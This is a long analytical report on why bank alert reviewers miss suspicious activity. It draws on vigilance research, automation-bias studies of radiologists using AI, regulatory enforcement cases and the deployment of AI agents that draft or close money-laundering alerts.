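A bank has little reason to expect reviewers' performance to drop steeply after half an hour. A reviewer whose mind wanders can look back at the screen and still find the restaurant's six deposits, whereas an observer in Mackworth's test who looked away for a second could miss the double jump for good. Donald Broadbent concluded in *Decision and Stress* that detections do not decline when signals stay in view. Reviewers also control their own pace, at least within a shift, and take minutes over each alert, so they do not face the fast, fleeting items that most reliably reduce discriminability.

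Lapses can still do harm if they occur just as the reviewer is deciding whether to open another record. Boredom may matter too, as it may have for Bank X's demoralised analysts. The airport results suggest that monotony isn't the main cause of screeners' misses, but those sessions lasted only half an hour, so they are weak evidence about reviewers who spend months on a queue with few suspicious alerts.

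The tendency to save effort carries over best to alert review. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe it using two thresholds from visual search research: as a session goes on, people stop searching sooner and require stronger evidence before saying "yes". For a reviewer with a backlog, this would mean opening fewer records per alert and accepting innocent explanations more readily. How many more cases are missed depends on how much searching the task needs. Experienced radiologists can often sense an abnormality at a glance, so they miss little by shortening the search, but a reviewer can't see at a glance that money passes through four shell companies. Alert review might therefore lose more detections than mammography for the same saving in time, although nobody has measured this.

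### Runs of similar decisions

A reviewer's last few decisions can affect the next one, as can the hours already worked. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016) found in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy* that people tend to alternate their answers more than the cases justify. In their experiment most similar to alert review, Indian loan officers with an average of ten years in banking judged real past applications in random order, six to a session. The researchers knew which loans had gone bad.

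One group of loan officers earned the same amount for every approval, whether or not the loan was good. These officers were 8 percentage points less likely to approve an application if they had just approved the previous one. Among those who usually approved between 30 and 70 percent of applications, the difference was 23 points. It was only about 5 points among similar officers whose pay depended on accuracy. Experience and more time spent on the file also weakened the effect.

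Chen and colleagues attribute this mainly to the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of one outcome makes the other more likely. They cannot exclude a contrast effect, in which an ordinary application looks worse after a good one. Most sessions had exactly four good loans out of six, so a good loan did make a bad one slightly more likely to come next. Officers who had noticed this should have used it most when they were paid for accuracy, but the effect was weakest then.

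The gambler's fallacy would make alert reviewers less likely to close by default. After thirty closures in a row, a reviewer might feel that a suspicious alert is due and be more willing to escalate the next one. Wolfe and colleagues proposed the opposite effect for image search, where a run of correct "no" answers makes people give up sooner. Both could happen at once, with a reviewer spending less time on each alert while growing uneasy about never escalating.

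The effect is probably small in a real queue, because it was strongest in people who said "yes" about half the time, and reviewers close more than 90 percent of alerts. It could matter more just after an escalation, when a second suspicious alert in a row seems unlikely to the reviewer. But if a group of linked accounts triggers several alerts together, the next alert is more likely than usual to be suspicious, and a reviewer who expects the run to end would close it.

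### Tiredness or expectation

A reviewer's criterion for escalating alerts can recover with rest, so a change that disappears after a break is not necessarily lost attention. This makes a break a less clear test of whether reviewers are tired or have learned to expect few suspicious alerts, even though in principle only tiredness recovers with rest. English mammography specialists read at least 5,000 women's images a year and know how rare cancer is, yet they began each session readier to recall women and grew stricter as it went on. They started with a recall rate of about 5 percent after at least eight hours away, but a lower one after shorter breaks, which had only partly reset them. Changes in the number of needless escalations help to distinguish lost attention from a stricter criterion.

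| | Failing attention | Saving effort during a session | Learned expectation of rarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First alerts of the day | Fewest misses | Slowest and most lenient decisions | Already strict |
| Later in the session | More misses, but needless escalations do not fall in step | Faster decisions, more misses, fewer needless escalations | No further change |
| After a break | Recovery | Full or partial recovery | No change |
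| After a move to a queue with more suspicious alerts | No lasting change | No lasting change | More lenient as the reviewer learns |

Most case-management systems presumably record when a reviewer closes or escalates each alert. A bank could use those times to plot the escalation rate and the time per alert against the number of alerts since the last break, as Taylor-Phillips and colleagues did. Because one alert can take longer than 20 minutes, the bank would need a longer gap between decisions, or a record of screen activity, to identify breaks. It should compare each reviewer's early decisions with the same person's late ones, so that differences between fast and slow reviewers aren't mistaken for fatigue.

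The order of the queue is a bigger problem. If the system puts high-risk alerts first, or reviewers do the easy ones before lunch, the escalation rate will vary over the day for reasons unrelated to tiredness. Randomising the order for a few weeks would remove this effect. If 10 percent of alerts led to an escalation in the first hour and 8 percent in the last, the usual sample-size formula gives about 3,200 alerts from each hour for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Twenty reviewers who each handle six alerts an hour would review that many in about 27 working days.

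Such a plot would show whether reviewers speed up and escalate less, and whether a break reverses these changes. A flat line would make tiredness an unlikely explanation for closures, but it wouldn't show whether a reviewer was right all day or too strict all day. A falling line would also be ambiguous, because most of the lost recalls among the English specialists were false alarms. The bank would need a second, independent review of closures from both ends of the day, or test alerts with known answers, to find out which late closures were wrong.

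## Experiments in which a machine reports nothing wrong

A reviewer who opens an alert with a no-concern draft reads that the alert looks harmless before examining the evidence. Radiologists are in a similar position when software marks suspicious areas on mammograms but leaves a cancer unmarked. Biopsies or later follow-up reveal which women had cancer, so researchers can count how often radiologists miss the cancers that the software left unmarked.

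### Cancers the AI left unmarked

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested ten readers from the screening programme of Britain's National Health Service, with a median of 14 years' experience. They first judged 60 mammograms on their own. Six weeks later they judged the same 60 with a commercial AI program, which marked any region it gave a suspicion score of at least 10 out of 100. An eye-tracker recorded where the readers looked.

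The AI had missed the cancer in 14 of the cases. Working alone, the readers found a median of 71 percent of these cancers, or about ten of the 14. With the AI they found 39 percent, or between five and six.

In another 14 cases, the AI had flagged a woman who had no cancer. The readers still raised fewer false alarms with the AI than on their own, correctly clearing 39 percent of these cases compared with 21 percent. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a harmless spot when working alone. Only two did so with the AI, although it displayed three marks, with scores of 35, 35 and 10 percent. The readers may have found such low scores reassuring.

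The readers therefore became less willing to recall women, whether or not they had cancer. On the criterion scale, the fall in detection corresponds to a shift of roughly 0.8 and the fall in false alarms to one of 0.5. Seeing the AI's output could have made the readers stricter, but all ten read without the AI first, so the design cannot separate its influence from anything else that changed between the two rounds. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the researchers' finding that eye movements changed only when the AI was wrong, which counts against a general change between rounds.

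Those eye movements changed very little. On the missed cancers, readers made 0.44 fixations a second instead of 0.47, a drop of about 6 percent, while detection nearly halved. Taib's team interprets this as reduced search effort. Each fixation was slightly shorter with the AI (0.54 seconds instead of 0.56) in the wrongly flagged cases, according to the study's abstract, though AuntMinnie attributes this to the missed cancers. It is impossible to tell from these averages whether readers stopped searching before their eyes landed on the cancer or saw it and dismissed it.

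The experiment did not test rarity, because 40 of the 60 women had cancer, compared with fewer than one in 100 in ordinary British screening. The AI was also wrong in 28 of the 60 cases, and the readers had little experience of using it. In a clinic where the AI is nearly always right, readers would have better reason to trust it and might check even less. In an accompanying editorial, the radiologist Clauser warned that even experienced colleagues used to a good system might overlook a decline in its performance after a software update.

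In an earlier experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues built up such trust on purpose. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for reporting findings, and gave them suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 percent.

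Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misjudged more than half of the wrongly labelled cases. These figures compare accuracy under wrong advice with accuracy under right advice, so they overstate the harm of wrong advice if right advice improved accuracy. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* reports that inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow suggestions that rated scans as more suspicious than they were, so the errors included excess suspicion as well as false reassurance.

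### Rare cancers and a red box

Experiments at the University of Warwick have combined machine advice with rare targets. In *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms* (2017), Kunar, Watson and colleagues pasted pictures of cancers into normal mammograms and asked untrained volunteers to find them. Some images had a red box that imitated computer-aided detection software, which marks suspicious areas for a radiologist. The volunteers knew that if there was a cancer, the box would usually, but not always, contain it.

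In the low-prevalence condition, 2 percent of images contained a cancer. Of every 100 cancers, 60 were inside a box, 20 were on an image with a box in the wrong place, and 20 were on an image with no box. The last group is the nearest equivalent to a suspicious alert with a no-concern draft.

Kunar and colleagues did this once with a single cancer that volunteers learned to recognise, and once with eight different masses, half of them benign. For each version, a separate group of 24 people searched without the machine. The table gives the results at low prevalence. The rows that combine all the images are calculated from the reported rates.

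| | One cancer to look for | Eight masses to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed, no machine | 10.2% | 20.0% |
| Cancers missed, inside the box | 5.6% | 3.0% |
| Cancers missed, outside the box | 14.8% | 24.4% |
| Cancers missed, no box on the image | 25.8% | 16.3% |
| All cancers missed, with the machine | 11.5% | 9.9% |
| False alarms, no machine | 0.2% | 13.1% |
| False alarms, with the machine | 2.2% | 35.9% |

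When there was one cancer to look for, people using the machine missed about a quarter of the cancers it had not marked with a box. Their miss rate was two and a half times that of the group working without the machine. Across all the cancers, the group with the machine did no better than the group without it.

Some of those extra misses could be a reasonable response to rarity. Only 20 of the 3,750 images without a box contained a cancer, or one in 188, whereas the group without the machine saw one in 50. The machine had sorted the images with its boxes, much as an AI agent would sort a bank's alerts. But if the volunteers had only become stricter about what they reported as cancer, they should also have raised fewer false alarms, and on images without a box they raised more (2.0 percent compared with 0.2). They also dismissed harmless images faster than the other group did, in 0.67 seconds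 compared with 0.93. Together, these results fit a lower quitting threshold better than a higher criterion. Tedium is another possible cause, since the volunteers with the machine looked at 5,000 images at low prevalence and the others at 1,000.

With eight masses to look for, volunteers who had the machine missed half as many cancers overall as the group without it, and slightly fewer of the cancers without a box. However, they also reported a mass in 32 percent of the harmless images without a box, compared with 13 percent in the other group. A rough calculation from these averages gives a d′ of about 1.4 with the machine and 2.0 without it. The volunteers with the machine were apparently worse at telling cancers from normal tissue, but they said "yes" so readily that they still caught most cancers. A bank reviewer who has to write up every escalation is unlikely to escalate as readily.

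A misplaced box also made people more likely to call a cancer benign after they had found it. They correctly judged 60 percent of the cancers they found outside a box to be cancerous, compared with 74 percent when there was no box. A reviewer could similarly notice the restaurant's six cash deposits but assume they are harmless because the agent's draft discusses only the wire transfers.

### Silence and an explicit all-clear

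A no-concern draft states explicitly that nothing is wrong, whereas a missing box only implies it. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, tested whether this makes a difference. They gave 152 untrained volunteers 300 mammograms, 30 of which contained a cancer. Messages beside the images flagged 20 of the cancers and 90 of the harmless images. Two groups of volunteers saw no message beside the other 190 images, while two more groups saw a message that cancer was absent or not likely.

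Volunteers missed more cancers when every image had a message. The gap between flagged and unflagged cancers also widened, and on unflagged images volunteers were less willing to report a cancer when they saw an explicit all-clear than when they saw a blank space. Rarity cannot explain this difference, because ten of the 190 unflagged images contained a cancer in every group. A blank space therefore gave volunteers the same information as the words "Cancer Absent".

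The experiment had no group without a machine, so it cannot show whether either kind of advice was worse than none. Volunteers who saw "Cancer Likely" on some images and nothing on the rest missed flagged cancers more often than unflagged ones, and Patterson and Kunar could not explain why. This result makes showing no message look better than it may be in comparisons between flagged and unflagged cancers. It does not explain the higher overall miss rate with a message on every image, because the extra misses were in one of the groups that saw messages only on some images.

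Volunteers missed the fewest cancers when the machine displayed a definite message, "Cancer Present", only for cases it flagged as suspicious. False alarms did not differ reliably between the four versions. A bank could imitate this by having its agent recommend escalations but provide only the evidence, without a verdict, for other alerts. Reviewers would soon learn what a missing recommendation meant, as the volunteers presumably did, but in this experiment showing no message still led to fewer misses than an explicit all-clear.

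### Looking first, and warnings that the machine errs

Another option is to withhold the advice until the person has decided. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, describe an earlier experiment by Kunar in which volunteers missed fewer cancers when they saw the boxes only after searching the mammogram themselves. When 10 percent of images contained cancer, volunteers missed 21 percent of the cancers, compared with 29 percent when the boxes appeared immediately, and false alarms did not increase.

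The improvement came from cancers outside a misplaced box. For cancers with no box on the image, seeing the advice after answering made no reliable difference. This is unsurprising, since someone who answers "no" and then sees no box is given no reason to look again. Volunteers also missed somewhat more of the correctly marked cancers when they answered first (11 percent instead of 6), perhaps because they were reluctant to change their minds.

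Reviewing a case before reading the agent's draft can protect a reviewer from a wrong no-concern draft only if that first review is thorough. A reviewer who knows the draft is waiting may treat the first decision as a formality. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reports another possible problem, among trainee radiologists who saw AI output after their own reading. Some kept their original rating but became more confident in it, mostly because they trusted the AI, which the study suggests may be passive reassurance. Even so, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the breast radiologist Pesapane describes reading the image before opening the AI's output as the available protection that takes the least effort.

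Kunar and Watson also tested warnings. In their first experiment, they told one group that the boxes greatly help people find cancers and another that incorrect boxes were likely to make them miss cancers. The two groups performed about equally well. The second experiment used a much stronger warning, which said that the boxes were often incorrect and that people should ignore them. People who received this warning missed fewer cancers outside a misplaced box and raised fewer false alarms than people encouraged to use the boxes, but they did not find more of the cancers that had no box.

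Half the images in those two experiments contained a target. When Kunar and Watson repeated the strong warning with cancers in 10 percent of images, it reduced false alarms but not misses. A warning seems to help people dismiss a mark they can see is wrong, but when an image has no mark, they have nothing to question. Reviewers can question the claim in an explicit no-concern draft, so a warning might work better there, although these experiments did not test written drafts.

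### Better overall, worse on the machine's misses

Other studies have found that people detect more cancers with AI. *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists* (Hall, 2026) reports that in a prospective study of 60 general radiologists and 35 breast specialists, AI support raised the general radiologists' cancer detection rate to a level similar to the specialists'.

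Gommers and colleagues had 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer, with and without AI. The radiologists detected 81.7 percent of cancers without AI and 87.2 percent with it, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2025), but the difference could have been chance. Reading took about the same time either way. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reports that, with AI, the radiologists were more accurate overall and concentrated their gaze on suspicious areas. This helps when the AI marks the right area, but it could also explain why readers overlook a cancer elsewhere.

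The results are consistent once we account for how many cancers the AI misses. Taib's team deliberately chose many cases in which the AI was wrong, including 14 of the 40 cancers. Losing 32 percentage points of detection on those 14 means missing about 4.5 more cancers, and readers would have to gain 17 points on the other 26 to make up for it. If the AI missed only one cancer in ten, the same 32-point loss would mean missing about three more of every 100 cancers, and readers would need to gain less than four points on the rest. This is the same break-even calculation as the one for drafted closures, but it uses measured losses instead of invented ones.

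Pathologists show the same pattern. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, describes an AI assistant that improved pathologists' overall performance but led them to follow wrong suggestions on hard cases.

The best evidence at natural prevalence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to ordinary screening or screening with AI. In ordinary screening, two radiologists read every woman's mammograms. In the other group, the AI first scored the images, and a second radiologist read only those with the highest scores. The final results, published in 2026, showed 1.55 interval cancers (those diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next appointment) per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial aimed to establish that screening with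 AI was no worse. Screening found 80.5 percent of cancers with AI and 73.8 percent without, and correctly cleared 98.5 percent of healthy women in both groups.

In MASAI, the women with lower scores resemble alerts with a no-concern draft, because a single radiologist checked their mammograms after an AI had rated them as less suspicious. Interval cancers did not increase, as they should have if those radiologists had missed many cancers they would otherwise have found and the AI had not made up for it elsewhere. But an AI that sorts well leaves few cancers among the low scores, so the trial provides little evidence about how carefully the radiologists checked them.

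This result applies to a bank only if its agent sorts alerts as well as the Swedish AI sorted mammograms. Researchers in Sweden could check the AI's sorting because a missed cancer usually causes symptoms or shows up at the next screening, but a bank has no such check on its agent.

### Radiologists who gave the AI too little weight

In 2023, Agarwal and colleagues reported a large experiment in which professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without an AI's estimated probabilities of disease. The AI alone was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but seeing its estimates did not improve their accuracy on average. Their accuracy did improve when they saw the patient's clinical history. The AI's estimates helped when they were close to 0% or 100% and reduced accuracy when they were in between.

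Agarwal's team compared the radiologists' answers with how an ideal reasoner would combine the two opinions, and found two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's estimate too little weight relative to their own judgement. They also treated the two as independent, although both came largely from the same image. The second mistake sometimes counteracts the first, because counting the same evidence twice makes people too confident when the AI agrees with them.

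This differs sharply from Dratsch's result, in which radiologists followed advice that was plainly wrong. One reason may be the format of the advice. Dratsch's participants saw a finished rating on the scale they had to use and could accept it, while Agarwal's saw probabilities and had to reach their own verdict. Another may be that Dratsch's team began with ten correct suggestions in a row. Both results fit Meyer and Kuchar's observation that people rely too much on poor aids and too little on good ones, since Dratsch's suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 cases and Agarwal's AI was better than most of its users.

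A no-concern draft is closer to Dratsch's finished rating, because the reviewer only has to confirm it. But reviewers may also distrust the agent, as Bank X's experience with its software suggests. If the agent is good, they will then waste time rechecking correct closures and may also close some of the suspicious alerts it flags. A bank that looked only for blind agreement would not notice those wrongly closed alerts.

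### Reasons, heatmaps and drafted replies

An explanation should help people catch a machine's mistakes if it shows them what to check, but it could also make a wrong answer more convincing. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive* reports a 2026 experiment by Pesapane and colleagues, who manipulated some of the AI advice that six breast radiologists received. The radiologists saw only the advice in one phase, and in another they also saw a heatmap, which colours the parts of an image that most influenced the AI.

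Without heatmaps, the least experienced radiologists wrongly followed the AI in 41.7 percent of the manipulated cases, and the most experienced in 30 percent. With heatmaps, the rate for the least experienced fell to 20 percent. According to AuntMinnieEurope, about one in five manipulated cases overall still led to a biased decision, and about one in six among the most experienced. Each experience group had only two radiologists, so these figures are better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size.

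A heatmap may have helped because a radiologist can quickly compare it with the image. If the coloured area contains nothing unusual, the advice looks doubtful. A heatmap should be less useful when the AI wrongly reports nothing abnormal, because the abnormality it missed is in an area with no colour. Pesapane warns that a heatmap shows where the AI found its evidence but not why, and can make a wrong assessment more convincing.

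Unlike a heatmap, a written draft includes an argument for its conclusion. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent, confident text makes people more likely to accept a wrong recommendation, but reports that none of the studies it identified tested this directly. A direct test would need to give people the same wrong verdict with and without a well-written justification.

The closest experiment comes from primary care, where some doctors now edit AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. In 2025 Biro and colleagues had 20 primary care physicians answer 18 simulated messages, each with a draft reply. Four of the drafts contained errors that could have harmed the patient. On average the physicians missed about two-thirds of these errors, and only one physician corrected all four. The physicians sent between 35 and 45 percent of the faulty drafts unedited.

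These errors were not especially rare, at four in 18, so the physicians did not need a long run of sound drafts to start missing faults. The experiment cannot show how much the drafts worsened their judgement, because a physician writing a reply from scratch has no planted error to miss. Alert review would allow a fair comparison between working with and without a draft, since the suspicious activity is in the customer's records either way.

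The physicians could find an error by comparing the draft with the patient's record or with what they knew about medicine. A wrong no-concern draft may contain no false statements. It could correctly report that the restaurant handles a lot of cash, has banked there for nine years and has never prompted a suspicious activity report, but leave out that its deposits doubled in one month. A reviewer who checked every sentence against the records would find each one accurate and would still have to look for the missing fact.

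## What banks' records and AI deployments show

Banks seldom re-review closed alerts, but regulators sometimes require it. In January 2023 New York's Department of Financial Services (NYDFS) penalised Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange with more than 100 million users, in a case that included a large re-review of closed alerts.

### A backlog cleared too fast

According to NYDFS's *Consent Order* (2023), Coinbase had more than 100,000 unreviewed alerts by the end of 2021, many of them months old. Its customers were making 25 times as many monthly transactions as in January 2020, and it had too few people to review the resulting alerts. Coinbase hired over a thousand contractors to work through the backlog, and in April 2022 it told NYDFS that the backlog was gone.

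Coinbase's own quality checks had already found serious problems in some of this work by March. In May it hired an audit firm to examine three contractors, which had together cleared about 73,000 alerts. More than half of the alerts the auditors sampled failed the check. One contractor failed on 96 percent of a sample of 186 for one kind of alert, and another failed on 73 percent for one kind. Coinbase decided to review all the alerts those two had cleared, about 11,000 and 41,000 respectively.

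A review can fail a quality check even if the reviewer was right to close the alert. NYDFS does not report how many of the alerts were suspicious, or exactly what the auditors counted as a failure. If Coinbase's alerts led to suspicious activity reports (SARs) at the average US bank's rate of about 4 percent, at most about four in every 100 closures could have been wrong. A contractor that failed on 96 of every 100 must then have closed at least 92 of them correctly but with poor work or poor records.

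NYDFS blamed the poor work on weak supervision. Coinbase's training was inadequate for so many contractors, and the company did not properly track who attended. The contractors did not always check quality to Coinbase's standards, and at first Coinbase had no system for auditing those checks. The rarity of suspicious alerts may have contributed, but it does not explain why these three contractors stood out. If all the contractors took alerts from the same backlog, they saw about the same share of suspicious ones.

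NYDFS also found examples of possible money laundering, suspected activity related to child sexual abuse material, and potential drug trafficking that Coinbase had not caught in time. It attributed the delays to the backlog. These examples are evidence of harm from delays in reviewing alerts, but they do not show that a reviewer read the evidence and dismissed it.

### Alerts that nobody examined

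Community Federal Savings Bank in New York used software to sort its alerts, and the software closed a very high percentage of them. In May, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises federally chartered banks, announced a *Consent Order* against the bank. According to the order, faults in the software's logic, data and methodology led it to close alerts that should have gone to a person. The bank neither admitted nor denied the findings. American Banker's *Sponsor bank for Wise, Crypto.com told to fix AML program* quotes a spokesperson as saying the repairs were "well underway".

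A high closure rate is not itself a fault, because a perfect system would close 95 percent of alerts if 95 percent were innocent. The OCC objected that some of the closed alerts needed review. No reviewer closed these alerts, so a reviewer's boredom or low expectations cannot explain the closures.

A case from the Netherlands looks more like closing by default. The Dutch central bank, DNB (2026), fined the payment company CCV €2.65 million after finding that it had not properly handled most of the alerts DNB examined. CCV had closed transactions in bulk without justification and had forwarded some alerts to a department that failed to review them. A reviewer who can close many alerts with one action can dismiss them out of habit without looking at any, much as volunteers in fast image searches habitually pressed the "no" key. But a manager might also order bulk closures to clear a queue,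 and DNB's summary does not explain why CCV used them.

CCV's reviewers also lacked information. For over two years its monitoring system did not receive all transactions completely and on time, and for 23 months it lacked the transaction profiles of 4,200 merchants, about 8 percent of the total. Without a profile, a reviewer has little to compare a merchant's takings with, which would lower discriminability regardless of how willing the reviewer was to escalate.

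### Failures with high-risk customers

Two other Dutch cases show failures in reviewing high-risk customers too. Suspicious activity is presumably more common among these customers, so rarity is probably not the only cause of misses.

DNB's *Fine for bunq B.V. for insufficient customer due diligence* (2025) concerns four customers whom the online bank bunq had classified as high-risk. DNB found that bunq had not investigated alerts about them deeply enough, and in some cases not at all. The bank also could not show why it had reported transactions in one case but not similar ones in another. A reviewer who had only become stricter about what to report would have closed both cases, so the inconsistency suggests that reviewers applied different standards or that one reviewer's standard changed from case to case. DNB fined bunq €2.6 million, and bunq appealed in November 2025.

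Staff at ABN AMRO, a large Dutch bank, found warning signs, including large, frequent commission payments and possible evasion of sanctions against Russia, but did not follow them far enough. According to DNB, the bank relied heavily on customers' explanations without adequately checking them, and often closed investigations while essential information was missing. In visual search terms, this is a low quitting threshold, because staff stopped before they had the evidence. The same would happen if the restaurant's owner attributed the six deposits to a busy month and nobody asked for the till records.

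### Misses that were not the reviewer's

A bank can also fail after its staff have recognised something suspicious. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority fined Nationwide, a building society, £44 million in a case that included a large fraud by one customer. The law firm Stephenson Harwood explains that Nationwide reported its suspicions about this customer to the authorities, but its policy was not to report the same matter again within three months, even when new suspicions arose. The monitoring system issued alerts only at the start of each month, and staff had 20 working days to investigate them, so almost two months could pass before anyone looked at a payment.

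Nationwide's monitoring system also did not use information such as a customer's expected income, according to Linklaters' *FCA fines Nationwide 44m for financial crime control failings*. The tax authority eventually discovered the fraud and, according to the FCA, recovered £26.5 million, leaving about £800,000 missing. Slow reviews, poor data and the reporting policy all contributed to the bank's failure to stop the fraud, but someone who knew only about the failure might blame a reviewer for closing an alert.

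Other cases involved staffing problems. Jenner & Block's *Fintech Focus* says regulators found that chronic understaffing in the compliance department of Shinhan Bank's American business contributed to a backlog of alerts and late SARs. Crowe's *Lessons From Recent BSA/AML Enforcement Actions* reports that several orders cited untrained staff or too few people to decide alerts.

The authorities in these cases blamed growth, understaffing, poor training, faulty data and weak supervision. None blamed the rarity of suspicious alerts, but this is weak evidence that rarity was harmless. A regulator investigates whether a firm broke the rules, and it can see a missing training record more easily than a change in how much evidence a reviewer demands. To detect an effect of rarity, it would need to compare the same reviewers on queues with different shares of suspicious alerts.

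### From a second look to a miss rate

Some orders require a re-review that could produce a miss rate. Community Federal must hire an independent consultant to look for suspicious activity the bank failed to report. The consultant will count the customers, accounts and transactions reviewed and list every SAR the bank should have filed, along with any recommendations the bank rejected. The results go to the bank's board and the OCC, but the order does not require the bank to publish them. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke describes a similar requirement at Patriot Bank.

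Even a published count of wrong closures would not be enough to calculate a miss rate, which also depends on how many suspicious alerts the reviewers caught. Suppose a bank closes 10,000 alerts and a second review finds that 200 of them, or 2 percent, were suspicious. If the bank's reviewers correctly escalated 300 suspicious alerts in the same period, they missed 200 out of 500, or 40 percent. If they correctly escalated 1,800, they missed 200 out of 2,000, or 10 percent.

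The second review may also be biased. Its staff know that the earlier closures are in doubt and that a regulator will read the result, so they have reason to call borderline cases suspicious. The radiologists Evans and colleagues studied likewise found more cancers in the laboratory, where they knew they were being tested. A re-review could also miss cases the first reviewers missed, if both reviews relied on the same incomplete file.

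Regulators do not choose these firms at random. Coinbase's audit was even more selective, sampling only contractors whose work already looked bad, so the 96 percent failure rate in that sample can't be generalized to the average contractor, let alone the average bank. Enforcement cases show how closures go wrong, but estimating how often they do would require a random sample of closures that also includes ordinary banks.

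### Agents that draft

AI agents are now changing the work that these regulators examined. FIS and the AI company Anthropic announced FIS's agent, which runs on Anthropic's Claude models, in May 2026, and FIS put it on general sale in October. The Paypers reports that the agent is meant to distinguish a seasonal rise in cash deposits from deposits deliberately kept below the reporting threshold, as in the restaurant example. Every statement in the agent's summary links to a source record, and an analyst must confirm each closure.

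Amalgamated Bank, which helped design the agent, expects it to cut the time for first-level alert review by more than 90 percent, for second-level investigations by about 98 percent, and for writing SARs by more than 80 percent. The bank projected these figures by comparing its current work with what it expects the agent to do.

The projection for first-level review implies that analysts will also do much less of the work other than gathering data. According to the figure FIS cites, assembling data takes 40 to 60 percent of investigation time, so an agent that did all of it would save at most 60 percent. To save 90 percent, the bank would also have to cut the remaining work by at least three-quarters. That work includes writing notes, which the agent can do, but also reading the evidence and deciding what it means.

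In a hypothetical case, a review now takes 30 minutes, 18 of them spent gathering data. Cutting the total by 90 percent would leave three minutes to read the draft, check the records and decide. That could be enough for most alerts, because most are innocent and the links make each statement quick to check. But it would leave little time to look for facts the draft omits, such as the month the restaurant's deposits doubled.

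According to The Tribune's *Agentic AI can cut banks' transaction monitoring workload by up to 50%*, the consulting firm McKinsey has seen a smaller saving at banks already using agents, which cut human processing time in these investigations by more than 40 percent. McKinsey also found that agents' reports were more complete than analysts' when measured against checklists.

A complete report is useful to an auditor, but its conclusion may still be wrong. A report on the restaurant could include the customer's history, the period examined and a source for every payment, and still wrongly recommend closing the alert. Conversely, a closure that the Coinbase audit found badly documented may be correct. In both cases a bank learns about the quality of the file but very little about missed launderers.

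McKinsey advises banks to keep people responsible for decisions and suggests that 30 to 50 percent of the agents in a network may need to work on quality assurance and traceability. Commerzbank's chief credit risk officer says in the report that all judgements remain with the bank's staff. A figure for how often those judgements differ from the agents' recommendations would be more informative, but The Tribune's account doesn't include one.

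### Agents that decide

Starling, a British online bank, uses AI for more than drafting. The Paypers (2026) reports that Starling's AI agent investigates an alert, writes the audit trail and issues a decision within 17 seconds. Starling has not disclosed how much people review these decisions, how many alerts the agent handles, what share of them are false positives, or how long investigations took before the agent was introduced.

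If no one checks the agent's closures, automation bias cannot affect them, but every suspicious alert the agent closes stays closed unless something else brings the customer to the bank's attention. This arrangement went wrong at Community Federal, though with different software, and nothing in Starling's announcement suggests that its agent has the same faults.

If staff check only a sample, they may miss occasional errors. In the earlier hypothetical queue, the agent recommended closing 860 alerts, five of them suspicious. If the bank let it close all 860 and had staff check a random 5 percent, the sample would have about a 23 percent chance of including at least one of the five, and staff would still have to recognise it as suspicious.

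Some suppliers, such as the software company Flagright, offer agents that can either prepare evidence for an analyst or close low-risk alerts on their own. In PYMNTS's *AI Forensics Takes Aim at Compliance Gridlock*, Flagright co-founder Madhu Nadig says that preparing the evidence can cut an average investigation from about five minutes to about one, and that agents could clear the low-risk alerts in a backlog of 100,000 in minutes. Coinbase had a backlog of about that size. Its contractors cleared it quickly, and Coinbase then had to review about 52,000 of the alerts again.

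Nadig recommends first testing an agent on a bank's past alerts and comparing its answers with the analysts' decisions. This measures how closely the agent matches the analysts, but it counts their mistakes as correct answers. Suppose the analysts wrongly closed 20 of 50 suspicious alerts. An agent that closed the same 20 would match them perfectly, while one that escalated all 50 would be marked wrong on 20. A bank that chose the agent with the higher agreement would therefore get the one that missed more suspicious alerts.

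### Analysts who see mostly true alerts

Analysts at OCBC, a bank in Singapore, review a queue where suspicious cases are the norm. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the bank's system for finding money mules. A statistical model scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases a week, and analysts can investigate about 100 of them. A language model then explains each high score using the ten factors that contributed most.

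The system ran for a month with three full-time analysts. They confirmed 89 percent of its alerts as mules, compared with 61 percent under the bank's previous rules, and the number of alerts rose from 211 to 302 a month. These figures imply about 269 confirmed mules a month instead of 129, and about 33 rejected alerts instead of 82. Most alerts were confirmed and each analyst had only about five per working day, so neither rarity nor volume should have pushed the analysts towards closing alerts.

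Signal detection theory predicts the opposite problem here. If 89 percent of alerts are true and both errors matter equally, a reviewer with a d′ of 2 does best to confirm almost every alert. Such a reviewer would miss only about 2 percent of the mules but would also confirm about half of the alerts on innocent customers, which could cause trouble for them.

The yield also depends on the analysts' verdicts. If a persuasive explanation led them to confirm an innocent customer as suspicious, the yield would go up. The reported comparison is between the old rules and the complete system, including its written explanations, so it cannot show whether any increase came from better alerts or from analysts confirming alerts more readily. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations may influence analysts' judgement.

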